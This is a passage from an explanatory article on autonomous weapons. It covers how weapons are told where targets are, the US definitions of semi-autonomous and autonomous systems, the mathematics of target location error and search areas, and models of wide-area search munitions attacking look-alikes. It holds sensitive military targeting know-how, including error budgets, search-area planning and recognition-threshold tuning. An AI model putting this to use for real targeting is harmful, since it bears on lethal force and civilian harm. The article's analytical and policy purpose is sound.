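# Delegating search and targeting to autonomous weapons: location error and collateral damage limits

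## How a weapon is told where its target is

An autonomous weapon is one that can find and attack a target without further human decisions once a person has activated it. With most guided weapons, a person finds the target, and the weapon's electronics control only the flight and sometimes a final correction of aim. Many designs fall between these two, and how much of the search a military leaves to the weapon depends largely on how well its staff know where the target is.

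A satellite image, a drone's video or a soldier with binoculars provides a reported position for the target, which is never exact. The distance between the reported and true positions is the target location error, and it grows if the target drives off after the report. Before an attack, commanders also estimate the collateral damage, meaning the incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects, and limit how much they will accept. Target location error and the collateral damage limit together determine how large an area a weapon may search without a person approving each attack.

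The main ways of directing a weapon can be compared using one imaginary target, starting with the methods that leave the weapon the least finding to do. The target is a mobile missile launcher, a heavy truck that carries ballistic missiles, parks to fire them and then leaves. A surveillance drone has photographed it at the edge of a wood, beside a road that fuel tankers and timber lorries also use. The methods differ in who supplies the position, who recognises the object as a launcher, and who can still stop the attack.

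### Fixed coordinates

In the simplest method, the weapon receives the coordinates of a point on the ground and flies there. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the examples of bombs that steer by satellite navigation and cruise missiles that compare the terrain beneath them with a stored map.

An analyst recognises the truck in the drone's photograph as a launcher and works out its coordinates. The weapon has no description of a launcher, so it would strike those coordinates even if there were only bare grass there.

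People can stop an attack after launch only if the weapon has a data link. Scharre and Horowitz note that crews can redirect the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, but nobody can recall a "fire and forget" weapon. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, so the people who ordered the strike may have no current view of the target when the missile hits. They have to decide before launch whether to strike, based on the nature of the target and a general idea of who is likely to be near it.

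Mistakes can still happen when people do the recognition. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran because their reportedly outdated data labelled it a military facility.

### Lock-on before launch

Other weapons carry a seeker, a sensor that can follow an object by its heat, radar echo or some other signal. In a lock-on before launch, the aircrew find the launcher on a display, point the seeker at it, check that the seeker is tracking it, and fire. The crew need the reported coordinates only to get within range. From then on the seeker continuously supplies the target's position, so the weapon can follow the launcher if it drives off.

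A person still identifies the target. The software then tracks that one object, which is much easier than identifying it. The crew can call off the attack at any time before release, but afterwards only if the weapon has a data link.

The drawback is that, before firing, the aircraft has to come close enough for the seeker to detect the launcher, which may mean flying within reach of air defences.

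### Lock-on after launch

To fire from further away, the crew send the weapon towards where they expect the launcher to be, and the seeker switches on near the end of the flight. The German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo worked this way in the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz stress that submarine crews found a particular ship before firing at it, rather than firing into open ocean in the hope that the torpedo would find one.

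A modern air-to-air missile can work in the same way. It may hold no data on the particular aircraft the pilot wants to hit. It flies to a point, switches on its seeker and homes on whatever fits its parameters. The pilot therefore has to time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view.

For the launcher, surveillance supplies the position and the seeker corrects it. An analyst recognised the truck in the photograph, and the weapon must now find it again. The weapon's recognition is weaker than the analyst's, because a seeker generally picks up an object of the right type. The belief that it is the same truck depends on there being nothing else of that type in view.

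Engineers call the space in which a seeker can pick up a target its acquisition basket. If a targeted launcher has moved outside the basket, the weapon misses it. If planners enlarge the basket to allow for movement, a fuel tanker may also fall inside it. A person can stop the attack during the flight only if there is a working link to the weapon.

### Area search

Suppose now that nobody has a photograph, but intelligence staff believe that launchers are operating somewhere in a wooded district, and a commander sends a weapon there to find one. People supply the boundaries of the search area (the ground or sea that the weapon may scan after launch), a time limit and a description of what to attack. The weapon's own sensor supplies the position if it finds something that matches the description.

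Automatic target recognition software handles recognition by comparing what a sensor detects with stored or learned descriptions of targets. The features that the weapon treats as marking a target make up its target profile. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports a widespread working assumption that such systems do not define their own target sets. Operators fix the profile in advance, and the system looks for objects that match it. In the example, a person has decided that launchers of a certain model may be attacked, and the software decides that the long vehicle under the trees is one of them.

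If the weapon has a communications link and someone is watching, that person can intervene after the weapon chooses a target, as long as a stop command can still work. Otherwise, the launch is the last human decision in the attack.

Automatic target recognition has uses beyond area search. It can help a weapon hit the one object that a person chose, which Scharre and Horowitz regard as a continuation of seventy years of practice. It is also used in tools that don't fire anything. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of ten Pentagon AI projects whose tasks include identifying targets automatically and processing surveillance. Officials on six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

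The weapon most often linked with area search is the loitering munition, which can stay in the air over an area during the search for a target and then dive on it. Scharre and Horowitz used the term more narrowly, for weapons that search for any member of a class of targets without the person who launched them knowing which one they will hit. Usage has since widened, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the American Switchblade 600 as a loitering munition, although operators largely piloted its earlier versions until the final dive. The term describes how the weapon flies, and either a person or the weapon itself may pick the target.

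### The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous

The most widely quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, the system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An operator is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and target selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

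The 2012 edition referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the newer text drops "human". The word "person" in that glossary preserves the meaning.

Under these definitions, attacks by fixed coordinates and by lock-on before launch are plainly semi-autonomous when they use guided weapons that the directive covers. (The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided bombs.) The Department of Defense also explicitly lists lock-on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's basket when the seeker switches on. Because this condition is about probability, the category allows for some chance that the wrong object is in the basket.

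Area search, unlike lock-on after launch, makes a weapon autonomous. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The Department of Defense expressly excludes general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of tank. "The launcher in this photograph" is therefore a selected target, but a weapon sent to find "any launcher of this model in this district" is autonomous.

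The directive calls an autonomous weapon an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" if people can step in and end an engagement, but still classes it as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three categories to popular phrases: a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for full autonomy. A weapon's category also depends on how it is used. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, Just Security reports, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. Used that way, the drone is reportedly semi-autonomous.

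The distinction between lock-on after launch and area search is clear in the definitions but less clear in the field. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The launcher poses the same problem. If it has left the wood by the time the weapon arrives, and the weapon widens its search and finds a launcher of the same model two valleys away, that may or may not be the one the analyst chose. Scharre and Horowitz thought that weapons might one day identify a particular vehicle by its unique signature, which would help. Without that ability, lock-on after launch gradually becomes area search as the position error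 grows, and the definitions set no distance or time at which the change happens.

This is a reason to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. Sari reaches a similar view on legal grounds. If "selecting" a target includes the operator's choice of a category, no weapon selects entirely by itself, but if it means only finding a particular object, the definition leaves out the operator's part. Sari would focus on how the work is divided between operator and system.

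The American definitions quoted above date from January 2023 and may also change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. NOTUS gives the deadline as early September.

### Why anyone wants a wide search

A commander would rather have a recent photograph of the target and a good data link to the weapon than have the weapon search an area on its own. Area search is attractive when either the photograph or the link is missing.

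The most obvious reason is that targets move. Crews of mobile launchers survive by leaving places where they have been seen, so a weapon that flies only to fixed coordinates is poorly suited to hitting them. Even a fast weapon can arrive too late if the intelligence is old. Analysts and commanders may have spent an hour on the report before anyone fired, and the launcher could have been driving the whole time. Some targets are also hard to find until they act, such as an air defence radar that its crew keep switched off. This is why Israel's Harpy, an early loitering munition, flies a search pattern over a wide area looking for radars that are transmitting.

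With a working link, an operator can look at the weapon's video, compare it with newer reports and either redirect the weapon or approve the attack. An enemy can prevent this by jamming the link. The Congressional Research Service says the expected benefit of lethal autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications are degraded or denied. According to Just Security, the drones Ukraine used in June 2025 against airfields deep inside Russia could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal, although operators had still picked the final targets on their screens. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U can reportedly choose targets without an operator.

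These reasons often apply together. The launcher most worth destroying is often deep in defended territory, where surveillance is patchy and jamming is heavy. This means the case for letting a weapon search for its target is strongest in areas where people have the least information about what else is there.

### Position error, search area and tolerated harm

A larger error in the target's position means the weapon must search a larger area, where it will encounter more objects that are not targets. How many of these encounters are acceptable depends on how much harm the commander will tolerate.

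In the example, if the photograph is a minute old, the weapon needs to scan little more than the edge of the wood. If it is an hour old, the launcher could be anywhere within an hour's drive, and a search with a fair chance of finding it must cover farms, villages and a good length of road. Most objects in that area will look nothing like a launcher, but some will be look-alikes, which are objects the sensor may mistake for the target, such as a fuel tanker, a timber lorry or perhaps a crane on a trailer. Each look-alike in the search area adds another chance of a wrong attack.

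The risk of a search depends on where it takes place. In a desert, the weapon might cross a lot of ground and encounter almost nothing, and an attack on an abandoned truck would waste a munition. On the edge of a town, a much smaller search could encounter dozens of vehicles with people in or beside them. Better recognition software lets a commander accept more encounters for the same risk, up to a point.

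An attack on the right target can also do harm, since the launcher may be parked next to a clinic. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for both dangers: force against things that nobody meant to attack, and unacceptable levels of collateral damage. It asks for the risk to be reduced to acceptable levels and states that this does not mean never attacking. Staff can estimate who is near a fixed set of coordinates before launch, but when a weapon searches an area, they don't yet know where it will attack, so the estimate has to cover every place in the area where it might find something to attack.

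## Target location error and how it grows with time

Some of a target's location error comes from the instruments, maps and arithmetic used to measure its position. The rest comes from the target's movement after the measurement, and grows for as long as the target may be driving. After half an hour of driving, the error from movement can easily be hundreds of times larger than the measurement error.

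### Where the error comes from

Suppose a soldier on a hill four kilometres from the parked missile launcher in the earlier example uses a satellite navigation receiver to find his own position, a laser rangefinder to measure the distance to the launcher and a digital compass to measure its direction. An error in his own position shifts the reported target position by the same amount, and a range error moves it towards him or away from him. A compass error moves it sideways by a distance that grows with range, so an error of half a degree shifts it 35 metres at four kilometres and 70 metres at eight.

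A drone's crew have the same problem, and errors in ground height add to it. A camera that looks down at a slant gives only a line of sight, and software places the target where that line meets the ground in its elevation data. If the camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal and the elevation data are wrong by 10 metres, the reported position is off by about 17 metres. The same elevation error would not shift the position if the camera pointed straight down.

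The coordinate system can add its own error. Coordinates depend on a datum, a mathematical model of the Earth's shape with a fixed point of origin. The same latitude and longitude can refer to points several hundred metres apart under different datums. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) calls the datum a critical consideration that people often overlook, and makes targeting staff responsible for converting coordinates into the terms the attacking system uses.

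The same guide sorts errors into blunders, systematic errors and random errors. Swapping two digits is a blunder. A misaligned compass causes a systematic error, because every bearing is off in the same direction, and taking more bearings with it won't help. Systematic errors stay in the result unless somebody can detect them, for instance by checking against a point whose position is already known. Random errors are the scatter that remains when a careful person repeats a measurement with a good instrument.

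A coordinate can have many digits and still be inaccurate. In an example from the U.S. Air Force, an analyst can measure an object in an image to the nearest six inches while the object's position on the Earth is uncertain by 100 feet. The analyst could use that image to measure a truck's length, but the truck's position may be too uncertain for bombing it.

### How the errors combine

Independent random errors partly cancel, so adding them directly would exaggerate the total. The usual method is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose the soldier's receiver has a standard deviation (σ) of 5 metres in each direction, his rangefinder 5 metres and his compass the 35 metres above. The combined error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 metres, along his line of sight and √(5² + 35²), or 35.4 metres, across it. A perfect satellite receiver would reduce the error across the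 line of sight only to 35 metres, so it makes more sense to spend money on a better compass.

The soldier's errors form a long, thin ellipse across his line of sight. Analysts often simplify by assuming a circular pattern, with the same σ in every direction and errors that follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The chance that the true position lies within a distance R of the reported one is then

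1 − e^(−R²/2σ²)

The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle that contains the true position half the time, and it equals 1.18σ. The radius that contains it 95 per cent of the time is 2.45σ. With a σ of 20 metres, the CEP is 24 metres and the 95 per cent radius is 49 metres.

That is about twice the radius and more than four times the area to search. A weapon that scanned only the CEP circle would have the target outside its search area half the time, even if the target never moved.

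People also quote accuracy at different probabilities. According to the U.S. Air Force, accuracy is traditionally quoted at 90 per cent for mapping data but at 50 per cent for certain weapons. With a σ of 20 metres, the 50 per cent radius is 24 metres and the 90 per cent radius is 43 metres. A planner who is told "24 metres" and takes it for the 90 per cent radius will think the position is nearly twice as accurate as it is.

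The formula does not account for blunders. With the same σ, it gives a one in a thousand chance that the target is more than 74 metres from its reported position. Swapping two digits in the coordinates could make the error several kilometres, and how often that happens depends on the staff and their checks.

Even with perfect coordinates, a weapon lands some distance from its aimpoint because of errors in its navigation and control. This delivery error combines with target location error in the same way, as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the coordinates have a CEP of 24 metres and the weapon has one of 5 metres, the total is 24.5 metres. Reducing the weapon's CEP to 1 metre would only reduce the total to 24.0 metres. Gunners divide the problem similarly. The first of the five requirements for accurate fire in the Marine Corps Gazette (2024) is the target's location and size.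 The other four are the firing unit's location, its weapon and ammunition data, the weather and the calculations.

The U.S. Air Force calls the full tally of error sources an "error budget", which staff use to check that no single source is excessive. It applies to attacks in which neither a seeker nor the aircrew corrects the aim just before impact. An error of 30 metres could make a small coordinate-guided bomb miss completely, but would add little to the area that a weapon must search if it already scans a square kilometre.

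### How accurate and how recent a report must be

A bomb that steers to coordinates needs the most accurate measurements of its target's location. In the 1990s, US analysts began taking these from pairs of high-resolution digital images of the same ground, which they viewed in stereo to measure height as well as latitude and longitude. Each product came with data on its accuracy. The US military calls this work mensuration and certifies the analysts who do it for coordinate-guided weapons.

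US joint fires doctrine also sorts reported positions into numbered accuracy categories, with Category I for the smallest errors. The person requesting an attack and the crew carrying it out can use these categories to discuss quickly whether a position is accurate enough for the weapon. Outsiders can't easily check the current category limits. *JFIRE* (2023), the standard pocket guide from the inter-service doctrine centre ALSSA, has restricted distribution, and a chart in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025) marks current joint publications as requiring a military access card.

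The Army's rules are more open. Its staffs write target selection standards, which a report must meet before anyone treats the object it describes as a target. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-60* (2023) bases them on the location accuracy the weapon needs, the size of the enemy activity, whether it is moving, and how old the information is. A report that fails describes only a "suspected target", which somebody must confirm before any attack. An older Army text, *Targeting, Target Acquisition, and the Military Decision Making Process*, stated more directly that reports that failed the standards were indicators and that units did not attack on them.

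The required accuracy depends on the weapon. In the U.S. Army's example, an enemy artillery battery may have to be located to within 150 metres for an attack by cannon, but only to within one kilometre for an attack by aircraft. This is likely because aircrew can look for the battery when they arrive, whereas an ordinary shell cannot correct for an inaccurate grid reference. A circle with a radius of one kilometre has about 44 times the area of one with a radius of 150 metres, and the Army relies on the crew's eyes and sensors to search the extra ground. A weapon that searches by itself would do this instead of the crew.

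The manual's sample standards set a maximum age and a maximum location error for each type of target. Units write their own standards, so the values below are examples.

| Type of target | Greatest age of report | Greatest location error |
|---|---|---|
| Tor air defence missile system | 15 minutes | 200 metres |
| Heavy multiple rocket launcher | 30 minutes | 100 metres |
| Counter-battery radar | 30 minutes | 200 metres |
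| Drone ground control station | 1 hour | 100 metres |
| Printing facility | 2 hours | 50 metres |
| Ammunition holding point | 6 hours | 200 metres |

The two limits for the rocket launcher make sense together only if the launcher is standing still. A truck doing 20 miles an hour (32 kilometres an hour) covers 100 metres in 11 seconds, and in 30 minutes it could be 16 kilometres away. The U.S. Army uses the term "dwell time" for how long its doctrine expects a target to stay in one place. Once a report is older than the dwell time, staff must verify it, however accurate and reliable it was. The age limit therefore depends on a judgement about enemy habits. If crews learn to leave sooner than the doctrine expects, a report can meet both limits even though the launcher has already left.

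The age of a target's location also has to be counted from when the sensor detected the target. The Army's target report has separate entries for that time and for when the report was written. If staff counted from the second, they would understate the age by however long the message took to prepare.

All this doctrine assumes that people find the target first and fire afterwards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), replaced by a July 2025 edition, required forces to be able to "acquire and identify intended targets prior to weapons release." A weapon sent to search an area finds its target after release, so before release people can check only the evidence that such a target is in the area and how old that evidence is.

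### When the target moves

During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than 4,700 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but postwar intelligence produced no proof that they destroyed any. These figures come from *Time-Critical Targeting*, a thesis by a US Air Force major (Marzolf, 2004). A launcher could leave its site within five minutes of firing, and sometimes nobody detected it before it fired.

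Suppose the launcher drives away at speed v and nobody sees which way it went. After a time t it can be anywhere within a distance vt of the site, which is a circle of area π(vt)². Doubling either the time or the speed quadruples that area.

Marzolf calculated this for vehicles traveling at 20 and 35 miles an hour, along with the number of munitions needed to search the area. He assumed that each munition was a small type, then in development, that could search 25 square miles on its own, and that their search areas did not overlap. The table below includes corrections to two of his entries.

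| Time since the vehicle left | Area at 20 mph (square miles) | Munitions | Area at 35 mph (square miles) | Munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35 | 2 | 107 | 5 |
| 15 minutes | 79 | 4 | 240 | 10 |
| 20 minutes | 140 | 6 | 427 | 18 |
| 30 minutes | 314 | 13 | 962 | 39 |

For a vehicle moving at 20 miles an hour for 30 minutes, Marzolf gave an area of 707 square miles and 29 munitions, which doesn't follow from the formula. The vehicle would cover ten miles in that time, and a circle with a ten-mile radius has an area of 314 square miles, which takes 13 munitions. His figure of 707 would be right for 45 minutes. The error carried over into his text, where he wrote that the number of munitions rises more than sevenfold between 15 and 30 minutes, when it rises from 4 to 13. He also made a trivial error in giving 17 munitions for 427 square miles, which is slightly too few.

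His argument still holds after the correction. A single truck moving at a modest speed with a half-hour start could be anywhere within 314 square miles (about 810 square kilometres), an area roughly half the size of Greater London.

The area also keeps growing while the weapons search it. Ten minutes after the launcher sets off at 20 miles an hour, the circle is expanding by about seven square miles a minute. Each munition in Marzolf's calculation takes about 15 minutes to scan its 25 square miles, which is less than two square miles a minute. If the launcher keeps going, two munitions that arrive then will search more slowly than the circle grows, as he acknowledges. The numbers of munitions in the table are enough only if the launcher stops when the munitions arrive.

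Once a vehicle is moving, the error in the original measurement hardly matters. A truck at 20 miles an hour covers the earlier example's 95 per cent radius of 49 metres in under six seconds. Strictly, the planner should add that radius to vt before working out the area, but after ten minutes vt is more than five kilometres, so better coordinates for the firing site would make no practical difference to the search.

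The formula gives the largest possible area because it assumes the driver may have gone at top speed in a straight line. It gives no probabilities within the circle. A crew that wants to hide may drive two miles to a barn and stay there, in which case searching most of the circle is wasted effort. If a vehicle keeps turning at random, the area where it is likely to be grows roughly in proportion to time rather than to the square of time. A planner who knows the crew's habits can search a smaller area first, but the crew may have changed those habits.

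### Roads, terrain and fresh sightings

Heavy trucks can't drive in every direction. Suppose the launcher starts from a crossroads and has to stay on one of four straight roads. After 15 minutes at 20 miles an hour, it could be up to five miles along any of them, so there are 20 miles of road to search. With a quarter of a mile on either side for hiding places, the search area is about 10 square miles, compared with 79 for the full circle. After 30 minutes, the areas are 20 and 314 square miles. The area along the roads grows in proportion to time, at least until the roads branch, and bends in the road reduce it further.

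Rivers, steep slopes and soft ground rule out more of the circle. But terrain can also help the driver hide. Marzolf notes that the mountains of Kosovo let armoured and motorised units disperse and hide almost anywhere during NATO's 1999 air campaign. A wooded valley may contain very little ground that a truck can reach, but it may still take a long time to search because the trees block the sensor's view.

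Limiting the search to roads reduces the risk of a wrong attack only as far as it excludes objects that the weapon could mistake for the launcher. The fuel tankers and timber lorries that resemble the launcher are on the roads too, so a search area that has shrunk by seven-eighths may still contain nearly all such objects.

A new sighting shrinks the search area more than any map can. In the formula, t is the time since someone last knew the target's position, not the time since launch. If a drone finds the launcher again and sends its position to the weapon over a data link one minute before the weapon arrives, the launcher can have moved only a third of a mile. The possible area is then about a third of a square mile, a hundredth of what it would be ten minutes after a sighting. A weapon that cannot receive updates, like the one in Marzolf's table, has to search an area based on the last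 sighting before launch.

This works only if the new sighting is of the same vehicle. The U.S. Army says that mobile targets often need continuous tracking to keep the position current. If the track breaks when the launcher drives under trees, a drone operator may see a timber lorry come out on the far side and mistake it for the launcher. The reported position may then be accurate to a few metres, but it is the lorry's position, and the launcher's last known position is still getting older.

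Without updates, the remaining option is to arrive sooner. Marzolf compared an aircraft flying at the speed of sound, which covers about 50 miles in five minutes, with a missile flying eight times as fast, which covers 400. The aircraft would take 40 minutes to reach a site 400 miles away, and by then the circle in which a 20 mph vehicle could be would have 64 times the area it had when the missile arrived. But a missile that fast could not steer to a moving target itself, and it would have to slow below the speed of sound to release munitions that could search.

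Marzolf preferred to have the weapons already circling when the launcher came out of hiding. That keeps t very short, but somebody must first predict where the launcher will appear. If intelligence staff can narrow the location down only to a district, the search area is large even before the launcher moves.

### Old records of fixed sites

Buildings don't move, so an accurate position for one stays accurate for years, but the description of its use can go out of date. A barracks may become a clinic, or a family may move into a disused depot. The mistaken strike on the girls' school in Iran seems to have relied on an outdated description.

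Target location error does not measure whether the description of a target is still correct. An analyst could re-measure a building's position to within three metres from this morning's satellite image and attach a ten-year-old description of the building. That report could meet strict limits on both age and location error, but the safety of the people inside depends on when someone last checked what the building was used for.

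When U.S. Army staff vet a proposed target, they assess its identification and significance separately from any problems with its location. In some situations they must also confirm positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target, before anyone may approve an attack. More surveillance doesn't always make identification possible. Marzolf quotes General Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's forces in the Kosovo war, as saying that even with the Air Force's reconnaissance it was "still impossible to determine what was inside vehicles and buildings". Clark added that his forces did not bomb those targets.

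## Searching an area and the chance of attacking the wrong object

A weapon that searches an area for a parked missile launcher may attack the launcher, attack something else, or reach the end of its flight without attacking anything. The chance of each outcome depends on how many look-alikes the area contains and how well the weapon's software distinguishes them from launchers.

The traditional measure of a munition was its chance of destroying the target it attacked. Rosario (2007) explains in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* that this measure left out the search, and so the possibility of attacking the wrong object or finding nothing. Starting with a 1998 paper by David Jacques and Robert Leblanc, researchers, mostly at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, derived formulas that include both possibilities.

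### One search, step by step

As the weapon flies, its sensor scans a strip of ground whose width engineers call the swath. Swath times speed gives the area covered per hour. Schulz (2003), in *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory*, simulated a weapon with a swath of 600 metres and a speed of 142.4 metres a second (513 kilometres an hour). It covers 308 square kilometres an hour, or 154 in a 30-minute flight. A truck driven for half an hour at 20 miles an hour could be anywhere within an area of 810 square kilometres, which one weapon would need more than two and a half hours to scan.

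When the sensor picks up an object, the recognition software declares whether it is a target. If it is not, the weapon flies on. If it is, the weapon dives. The weapon has one warhead and destroys itself in the attack, so the search ends there even if the declaration was wrong. For example, a weapon that mistakenly dives on a fuel tanker in the third minute of its search can't attack the launcher it would have passed in the twentieth minute.

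Search theory began in the 1940s with the hunt for German submarines, and its main concern was how to find something with limited time and effort. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, notes that work in the early 1970s included false targets but assumed that the searcher would never mistake one for the real thing. Under that assumption, a false contact could waste time but could not lead to an attack on the wrong object.

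For a single-use weapon, the important quantity is the expected number of wrong attacks per square kilometre, which is the density of look-alikes multiplied by the false report rate. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, reports that earlier analyses found this to be the most critical factor in the success of such weapons. For a search area of 50 square kilometres and one expected wrong attack per 100 square kilometres, his formula gives the weapon a 79 per cent chance of reaching the target before it attacks anything else. With one expected wrong attack per ten square kilometres, the chance is 20 per cent.

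The rate of wrong attacks depends on the place as well as the weapon. Jacques expects it to be much lower when a weapon searches for a Scud launcher in the desert than when it searches for a command van near a highway intersection. A manufacturer therefore can't give one rate that holds everywhere.

### The confusion matrix and the operating curve

Engineers list the software's possible decisions in a table called a confusion matrix. The simplest version has two columns for what the object is and two rows for how the software classifies it.

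| | Object is a target | Object is a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon declares a target | Right attack (recognition rate, *p*) | Wrong attack (false report rate, *q*) |
| Weapon declares no target | Missed target (1 − *p*) | Look-alike ignored (1 − *q*) |

Each column adds up to one because the software has to make a declaration about every object. The two columns are separate measurements, so a single "accuracy" figure can mislead. In one of Schulz's examples, the software is right 85 per cent of the time about both targets and look-alikes, and the area holds one target and an expected ten look-alikes. The weapon then has a 44 per cent chance of attacking the target and a 53 per cent chance of attacking a look-alike, because there are about ten look-alikes to misidentify and only one target to identify correctly. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the chances are 75 and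 22 per cent.

Jacques adds a column to the matrix for each kind of vehicle that resembles the target, partly so that analysts can estimate the harm to civilian vehicles. Software with no stored description of a timber lorry can only classify it as a target or as general clutter.

The software declares an object a target if it matches the description closely enough to meet a set threshold. Loosening the threshold raises both the recognition rate and the false report rate, and tightening it lowers both. A launcher under camouflage netting may match poorly, so a strict threshold would miss it. A looser threshold would catch more netted launchers, but it would also accept tankers that look like launchers from a certain angle.

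A graph of one rate against the other, over all possible thresholds, is the receiver operating characteristic, or operating curve. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, took theirs from a statistical method for combining studies of medical tests:

*q* = *p* / (*c* − (*c* − 1)*p*)

The number *c* measures how well the sensor and software separate targets from look-alikes. If *c* is 1, the weapon is as likely to declare a look-alike a target as it is a real target, so the software is guessing. If *c* is 100, the odds that the weapon declares an object a target are 100 times higher for a real target than for a look-alike. The value of *c* also depends on the weapon's speed, height and viewing angle.

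Kish and colleagues used 100 in all their examples. With that value, a weapon that recognises half the targets it meets will attack 1 per cent of the look-alikes it meets. At a recognition rate of 90 per cent it will attack 8 per cent of them, and at 99 per cent it will attack half. Recognising the last few targets leads to many more wrong attacks, so requiring a weapon to "never miss" is dangerous wherever there are look-alikes.

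### A ceiling on wrong attacks

Kish and colleagues looked for the threshold that gives the best chance of attacking the target while keeping the probability of a false attack below a limit set by the designer or mission planner. They considered this limit crucial to making autonomous weapons acceptable to the forces that would use them.

In their first case, there is one target, equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and the look-alikes lie scattered at random. If *N* is the expected number of look-alikes and the weapon scans the whole area once with a fixed threshold, then

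chance of attacking the target = *p* × (1 − e^(−*qN*)) / (*qN*)

chance of attacking a look-alike = 1 − (chance of attacking the target) − (1 − *p*) × e^(−*qN*)

The product *qN* is the expected number of wrong declarations if the weapon could keep flying after each one. The chance of searching the whole area without making one is e^(−*qN*). The target may turn up early or late in the search, so the first formula averages the chance of reaching it without a wrong declaration over all its possible positions, then multiplies by the chance of recognising it. The last term of the second formula is the chance that the weapon attacks nothing because it makes no wrong declaration and fails to recognise the target.

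The paper's example has 25 expected look-alikes. The second and third rows below show the paper's results with a 20 per cent ceiling and with no ceiling. The other two rows apply the same formulas to a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Recognition rate | False report rate | Attacks the target | Attacks a look-alike | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| 56.3% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 20.0% | 31.7% |
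| 72.3% | 2.5% | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 38% | 61% | 1% |

Without a ceiling, the weapon's chance of attacking the target is at most 53.5 per cent, and at that setting its chance of attacking a look-alike is 31.8 per cent. The software mistakes each look-alike for the target only one time in 40, but the weapon encounters many of them. Loosening the threshold further lowers the chance of attacking the target and raises the chance of attacking a look-alike, because the weapon usually uses its one attack on a look-alike before it reaches the target.

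The 20 per cent ceiling prevents more than a third of the wrong attacks and lowers the success rate by about five percentage points. Most of the affected searches end with no attack instead, which raises the share of such searches from about one in seven to almost one in three. A commander who counts unused weapons as failures will see this as a serious drawback, but one who is worried about the people in the tankers will probably think the ceiling is worth it.

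The 20 per cent figure is an illustration and would be high for real use near civilians. If a commander sent ten such weapons into ten separate areas, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be 89 per cent.

The model also counts every wrong attack equally. Kish lists decoys, objects of little military value and non-combatants as false targets, and imagines the headlines after an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus. A 20 per cent false attack probability could be the chance of wasting a munition on a wreck or of killing a family, depending on what the look-alikes are.

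### Changing the threshold during the flight

The threshold can change during the search. Without a ceiling, the best schedule in the first case starts strict and loosens until, near the end, the weapon attacks everything it meets. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. Rosario explains that a single-use weapon about to run out of fuel will be lost anyway, so it may as well risk an attack.

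That is sensible if a wrong attack wastes only the weapon. If the look-alikes have people in them, those in the last villages on the route face a much higher risk than those in the first, only because of the search order. A ceiling flattens the schedule, and a strict one makes it almost constant. Since the best varying schedule was at most 3.4 per cent better than the best fixed threshold, a commander could rule out varying the threshold and lose very little.

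The second case has several targets and many look-alikes, both scattered at random. With five expected targets and 50 expected look-alikes, the best fixed threshold gives a 79.3 per cent chance of attacking a target and a 16.1 per cent chance of attacking a look-alike. Capping the chance of attacking a look-alike at 10 per cent lowers the chance of attacking a target to 71.1 per cent. There are twice as many look-alikes as in the first case, but the false attack probability is about half as high because the weapon is likely to find one of the five targets early, which ends the search. Varying the threshold again adds little, at most 3.6 per cent.

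This result depends heavily on the intelligence about the targets. If all five have left, the same weapon, with its threshold set for the 10 per cent ceiling, has a 19 per cent chance of attacking a look-alike.

### Searching around a reported position

The third case most resembles the example of the launcher in the drone's photograph. Someone has reported the target's position, with an error that follows a normal distribution with the same σ in every direction. The weapon starts there and searches outwards in rings.

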